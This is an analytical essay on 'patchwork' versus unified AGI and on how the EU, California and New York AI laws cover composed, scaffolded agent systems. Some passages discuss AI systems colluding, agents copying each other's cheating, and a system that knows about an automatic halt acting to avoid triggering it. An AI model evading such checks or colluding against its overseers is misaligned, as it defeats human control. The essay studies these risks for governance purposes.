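The proposed market would keep agents away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, or allow only monitored connections. People use agents very differently now. For example, owners of OpenClaw agents have given them mail passwords and browser cookies. *Virtual Agent Economies* treats an agent economy that forms on its own, with open boundaries, as the default. Anyone who wants a closed economy would have to design it deliberately and persuade people to give up some convenience.

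Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think a network of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch messages and payments more easily than they can read the inside of a neural network. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, but it depends on the agents communicating in a form that people can follow.

### Would one agent do better than a collection?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people will prefer AI that acts to AI that only advises. The first reason is economic and rests on Amdahl's law. If a person must approve each trade at a trading firm, and approval takes half the time of every decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed, so competitors will remove the person.

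Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system better at learning. An image classifier with 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat needs more cat photos, and a system that can choose its own data can find them. An agent can also choose not to act and work just as a tool would. So the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

The growth of agents since then supports Gwern's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies deliberately make their models more agent-like because customers want it, and that models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. But this argument counts only against relying on tools that can't act. Drexler's services can include agents, and the hospital's scheduler could book operating theatres by itself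 without having wider goals. Drexler also holds that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loops, so oversight need not slow research as much as approving every step would.

In *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), Ngo (2019) objects that weak services are easy to keep safe but hard to combine into anything competitive, while powerful ones are useful but hard to keep safe. This objection applies even to services that act. Many tasks also don't split into parts. As Ngo wrote the essay, his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, kept changing and affected every paragraph. It is hard to see how one service could hold that impression and pass it to another that does the writing.

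Ngo argues that training can find better parts for an intelligent system, and better connections between them, than people can design. When developers train a whole system "end to end", every part adjusts to the others. If people have to specify each part's job and understand what it sends to the next, they rule out most of the arrangements that training could find. Many tasks also need the same abilities, such as understanding language, so building them separately into every service is wasteful.

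The economist Robin Hanson thinks that critics like Ngo expect too much concentration. *How Lumpy AI Services?* compares their view with the prediction by Karl Marx and others that one monopolist would dominate each industry, and that these monopolists would then merge into a few giant firms. Firms grow when their activities need close coordination or when contracts with outside suppliers are hard to write. Otherwise, buying from someone else is usually cheaper, and most economies have kept firms of many sizes. Hanson expects large AI systems to have a lot of internal structure for similar reasons, and had argued earlier that single innovations are seldom big enough to let one small project overtake the world.

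Events have supported Ngo and Hanson on different points. Training one general model for many tasks worked far better than building a separate system for each, as Ngo's argument implies, and developers have moved some useful inventions from the surrounding system into the model. Because training is expensive, a few companies have the strongest models, a kind of concentration that Hanson plays down. But none of those companies has left the others far behind, and open-weight models follow within months. Many firms also build their own tools and scaffolds around the models, much as Hanson would expect.

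### Is something missing from language models?

Steven Byrnes doubts that any collection of today's models will amount to general intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered, and his evidence is the human brain. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome and evolved from that of our ape ancestors in a short time, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign of the brain. A person can also learn industrial design without a research project to adapt their brain to it.

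Byrnes thinks language models lack this core and that engineers make up for it with huge amounts of computation and work. He expects that no improvement in training or scaffolding will let the models found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He thinks that once somebody finds the right algorithm, training a human-level system might take a single gaming graphics card, and getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of work or less.

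If Byrnes is right, the safeguards in an agent market would be in the wrong place, because the dangerous system could come from a small team with cheap hardware. The brain shows that some algorithm can produce general intelligence from modest resources. Language models might still get there with more resources, and Byrnes says the essay won't argue that they can't. The rockets are also weak evidence for what a single brain can do, since building them took thousands of people, a lot of equipment and centuries of written knowledge.

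A common reply to Byrnes is that if a much better algorithm existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes answered in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, had also remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize. Mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026. The proof is consistent with Byrnes's answer, since a problem can stay open for a long time and still have a solution. But it weakens his prediction, in the same essay, that language models will be no more than a helpful research tool, like a search engine, in finding the new algorithm. AI systems that can help solve such a problem might also do much of the work of finding the algorithm. In that case, Byrnes and Drexler could both be right, because a collection of AI services could invent the algorithm that replaces them.

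### What people have actually built

Ngo described another possibility in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). Whoever trains a general system will have good reason to run many copies of it, and the copies will get more done if they share what they learn. Ngo calls such a group of copies a collective AGI.

| Picture | How general is each part? | What connects the parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive services | Usually narrow | Interfaces made for particular tasks |
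| Patchwork AGI | Less general than a person, with different skills | Delegation and trade |
| One unified system | The parts have no separate role | Training fits them together |
| Collective AGI | General | Communication between similar agents |

The most impressive systems of 2026 most resemble the last row. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, all running on one OpenAI model or its successor. The 949 sessions that searched for new enzymes all used Claude. The scaffold gave agents different jobs, such as planning or reviewing, but these were roles that one model could switch between rather than separate abilities.

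Narrower components still matter. Claude used specialized programs to design proteins, and Lean checked the Navier–Stokes proof. But a general model chooses the tools and interprets the results in these systems, so "a world of narrow services" doesn't describe them well. Nor does "a single isolated mind", since thousands of copies of the model exchange messages and depend on outside software. Most of the generality is in the model, and the collection adds speed, tools, checking and the ability to explore many ideas at once.

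The match with Ngo's picture isn't perfect either, because Ngo assumed that each member would be generally intelligent, and people still disagree about whether the models of 2026 are. Ngo also expected a collective to be less efficient than one unified system but easier to reorganize. Ngo suggests that a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, but it is far easier to improve how two people cooperate than to redesign a brain. OpenAI's researchers used this flexibility when they moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups during the run.

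### Does a catastrophe need a system with its own goals?

The older fear about superintelligence is that one system will pursue a goal its makers didn't intend and resist anyone who tries to stop it. If that is the only route to catastrophe, the priority is to understand and control the goals of individual models, and a collection of services with limited tasks would be fairly safe. But testing each part isn't enough if a collection can cause a catastrophe even when none of its parts has such a goal.

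People can give AI systems harmful goals. Drexler's report warns that services could empower malicious people, disrupt societies and make products more addictive. Alexander mentions criminals, enemy militaries and an endlessly addictive social network. He also cites AI researcher Paul Christiano's concern that AI may be better at pursuing things that are easy to measure, such as clicks and profits, than at giving users something of real value. That would strengthen some of the worst tendencies in society even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. In the wave of AI-assisted break-ins in 2026, a milder case of misuse, ordinary agents followed criminals' instructions.

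Harm can also come from the way agents interact. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two shops each use a program designed to raise that shop's profit. Each program learns that when it cuts its price, the other soon does the same and both earn less, so both keep prices high. Customers pay more, as they would if the shops had illegally agreed to fix prices, even though they made no such agreement. An inspector who examined either program alone would find only an instruction to make money.

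So far, the evidence for this kind of harm comes from small cases and experiments, such as the one in which agents copied each other's cheating. High prices fall short of a catastrophe, which would probably require many agents controlling something vital, such as power grids or weapons, and people too slow or too dependent to intervene. Competition makes that more plausible. Ngo expects companies to remove managers who can no longer improve on an AI's decisions, until one combined system runs the business with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this is dangerous.

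A collection of services may even pose a danger similar to that of a single agent with its own goals. Somebody has to combine the services for each new task, and Ngo suspects that an "overseer" service able to do this would need broad knowledge and long-term plans. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler would probably split the overseer into smaller services too, so the disagreement is again about whether the split version could compete with a single overseer.

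The type of danger affects which safeguards work. An automatic halt may be enough when agents accidentally push each other into extreme behavior, as it can be in a stock market crash. It is less reliable against a system that has information about the halt and acts to avoid triggering it.

Drexler thinks that collusion between advanced AI systems is easy to disrupt, especially when the systems differ from one another and compete to find each other's mistakes. The large collections of AI agents in 2026 mostly lack that variety. Tomašev and colleagues list running copies of one model as an advantage, because the copies are less likely to work against each other. But if the model has learned a harmful goal, every copy has it, and 10,000 agents could behave much like the single system Drexler hoped to avoid.

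## Can laws and safety rules aimed at single models cover composed systems?

A developer can test one copy of a model thoroughly and still not know what 10,000 copies will do together, or what the model will be able to do in a scaffold someone else builds next year. But the main laws on powerful AI start from the individual model, and mostly from how much computation the developer used to train it.

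Training compute is a practical basis for a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders have some chance of checking it. But the figure stops growing when training ends, while people can keep finding ways to get more from the model. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations and a model took 3 × 10^24 to train. If tools and better prompts give it a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some task, it will do that task about as well as a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The law would cover only the model trained with more compute.

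Test scores also go out of date. A scaffold that kept the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro from giving up roughly doubled its score at exploiting browser flaws. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that people can misuse models in combination even when evaluators would judge each one safe.

### What brings a model under the law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as the risk of enabling large cyberattacks. *Article 51* (European Commission, text as of July 27, 2026) presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers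 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months, and noted that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the threshold as under review. Raising it would let regulators concentrate on the strongest models, but would leave out more of the mid-level models that people build into larger systems.

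The EU AI Act lets the European Commission place a model in the systemic-risk group even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission accepts that such a model may be dangerous because of its "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". The criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, according to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The Commission adds that these criteria can be decisive for the models inside AI agents.

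However, the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, not on whoever built the scaffold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model become its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Writing a scaffold uses no training computation, so it doesn't make someone the model's provider. The finished product counts as an "AI system", and the Act's strictest requirements for systems depend on their intended use, for example in hiring or law enforcement. While preparing the law, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no obligations under it.

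The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and counts the computation for the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications." The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same threshold and nearly the same definitions, but developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

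| Rules | What triggers them | If someone adds a scaffold or tools |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations in training, or a decision by the Commission | The count stays the same, but the Commission can consider tools and autonomy |
| EU code of practice | A systemic-risk model whose provider has signed the code | The provider must test with realistic scaffolds and reassess after important changes |
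| California | Over 10^26 operations, including the developer's later training | The count stays the same, but a "substantially modified" model needs a new public report |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same as California | The same as California |

In both states, large developers must publish how they decide whether a model is "substantially modified". A developer that gives its model powerful new tools might therefore have to report again, but it largely sets the criteria itself. An outside company that adds the same tools has no such duty unless it is also a frontier developer. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier state bill that never became law would have counted access to tools or combination with other software as a modification in itself.

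The definition of catastrophic risk deals with composed systems directly. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. If the model did materially contribute, the harm counts, whatever else was in the system. The rule is sensible but may be hard to apply when the model and the scaffold achieve little without each other. A court would presumably ask whether the attack would have worked with an ordinary model, and answering that would require an experiment.

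The definition also excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form". This exclusion clearly applies to a textbook passage, but it is less clear whether it applies to a conclusion that a search system has drawn from forty public papers, none of which states it.

Finally, California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The AI-assisted break-ins of autumn 2026 were spread over many organizations, so each break-in could fall far below that threshold even if the total damage were enormous. The law's opening findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From 2027, a state department will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

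### Testing a model with its likely surroundings

Regulators can keep the single model as the legal unit and still require its developer to test it as part of a system. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) takes this approach. Companies can use the code to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, "and not AI systems", but it tells them to consider other software that people may connect to the model and the computing power available when the model runs.

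In practice, a company that has signed the code must do the following:

1. Before release, it tests the model with scaffolds and tools at least as good as those that likely attackers could build, and with the kind of scaffold it expects ordinary customers to use.
2. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for tests that underestimated the model and for improvements that come later.
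3. After release, it watches for new uses, for example by monitoring software repositories and public forums.
4. It updates its risk report if something important changes, such as access to new tools, more computation per task or a new way of building the model into systems. If the company makes the change itself, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get it.

For its most capable models, the company also has to update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one that has already passed. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well.

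Some of this was already common practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares how developers run dangerous-capability tests, lists flexible token limits in cyberattack tests and scores based on five attempts in tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts reveal more than one, but an attacker may make many more. The tester could allow for this by estimating the chance of success per attempt and calculating the chance of at least one success in many attempts. However, an attacker can use all those attempts only if failures have few consequences and successes are easy to recognize.

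It is harder to decide how large the safety margin should be. Suppose a company treats a score of 50% on a cyberattack test as dangerous, and its model scores 35% in the best scaffold its staff can write. If they allow a margin of 10 points for better scaffolds before the next review, the model passes with 5 points to spare. That margin would have been enough for most pairs of model and scaffold in the crossed experiments on programming, where competent scaffolds usually performed about equally well. But the scaffold that kept MiMo going added almost 35 points, and a gain that large would take this model to about 70%. A margin based on typical gains will therefore usually be enough but occasionally be far too small, while one large enough for the rare cases would hold back many models that never become dangerous.

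Retesting catches some of these surprises, but it is much more useful for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can add a safeguard, restrict some customers or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, although the code mentions withdrawing or recalling a model. Before releasing open weights, a developer needs to allow for years of other people's improvements, even though it is hard to predict just six months of them.

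### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In November and December 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued about how to slow the development of stronger models. Some of their proposals would cover composed systems better than others.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested yardstick, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

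perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is useful because it changes smoothly as models improve, and because models that predict text better have generally been better at many other things.

Perplexity is a property of the model, though, and scaffolds don't change it. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup with the same weights, and therefore the same perplexity. A limit on perplexity would not cover what a system gains from a code runner, a proof checker or another 10,000 agents. Retrieval is harder to classify because it can improve prediction directly, as RETRO's database did. Any agreement would have to specify whether such a database counts toward the limit. If it didn't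 count, a company could keep its model within the limit and move some of the knowledge into the database.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model a far better programmer without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit would therefore have a strong reason to invest in reinforcement learning or scaffolds.

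Kaplan's objections are convincing if perplexity is the only measure, but weaker if it is one of several. Because the model usually matters more than the choice between good scaffolds, even an imperfect limit on models would probably slow much of the progress. Catching the rest would require a second test that measures what the model can do in the best available system.

Dario Amodei's plan relies more on testing. In September, he called for a slowdown and asked for outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this was already law in Europe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei outlined American legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the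 companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

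Sacks has a point about incentives, since a large company can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a new one. But evaluators inside a company would be well placed to judge composed systems because they could see which scaffolds staff use and how many agents run at once. Outsiders could not see this when OpenAI's agents were working on the Navier–Stokes problem. A waiting period would also give testers time to try better scaffolds before the model starts contributing to its successor.

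The wait's weak point is its trigger, which depends on a much stronger model. A much better scaffold around an existing model might not set it off. AlphaEvolve is a small early example, since it used existing Gemini models to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. One remedy would be to start the wait whenever the whole system becomes much better at AI research, whichever component has improved.

### Restricting the components

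Governments and companies can also restrict access to the components themselves. In June 2026 the Trump administration shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then allowed the company to offer it again to a limited group of approved organizations. It also asked OpenAI, on national security grounds, to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported that a range of security tools already rivalled these models at finding and exploiting serious flaws. AISLE's system, for example, had found 6 of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview had found one.

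That comparison doesn't show that the limits were pointless, because it concerns finding flaws in one program, and the model's greatest advantage at the time was in turning flaws into working attacks. AISLE's system also uses some proprietary models alongside its open ones, so a supplier or a government could cut off part of it. The stronger objection is that the limits also kept defenders from using the models. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies without Mythos could still find plenty of flaws in their own code with older models. If he is right, neither defenders nor attackers with those older models lost much because of the limits.

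Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to change the component itself. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports the effect on a hacking test:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
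| Kimi K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Most of the skill evidently came from general programming and reasoning ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. A scaffold can also recover some of the lost performance by trying a task more than once. If the model had an 81% chance of success on every task, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a second attempt would help less than that. An attacker can also get around the removal by supplying the missing documents through retrieval.

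Removing training data still has one advantage for an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, but they have to find knowledge it never learned somewhere else. That takes some effort and skill, which may discourage the least capable attackers.

It is sometimes better to restrict a component other than the model. The AI Act bans scraping the internet or security-camera footage to build face recognition databases. A system like I-XRAY needs such a database, so the ban works whichever language model the system uses. Similarly, checks by laboratories that make proteins to order apply to a harmful design whether it came from a frontier model, an old model in a clever scaffold or a person.

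Whether to restrict models or protect targets depends on the type of cyberattack. Restricting access to a frontier model does very little to stop attacks on old weaknesses, because those attacks need only ordinary components. Against them, Axios' experts recommend basic precautions: controlling who can reach which data, keeping track of accounts and passwords, and fixing known flaws.

When the target is a well-protected network, such as the one in Britain's Zero Energy test, the choice of model has determined whether an attack succeeds. Restricting a model can delay such attacks, probably by about four to six months, which is how far open-weight models trail the best ones. Even slow organizations often install a fix within weeks, so a few months is long enough to matter, especially if trusted defenders can use the restricted model to look for flaws in the meantime. The June limits on Mythos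 5 eventually came close to this arrangement.

A four-month delay helps organizations much less if they can't use the time. At least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Verizon figures cited by Axios, and many mid-sized companies lack the money or staff to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. A bank can spend the four months testing and repairing its systems, but a small firm with no security staff may be just as exposed at the end unless its software suppliers have made the repairs and installed them automatically.
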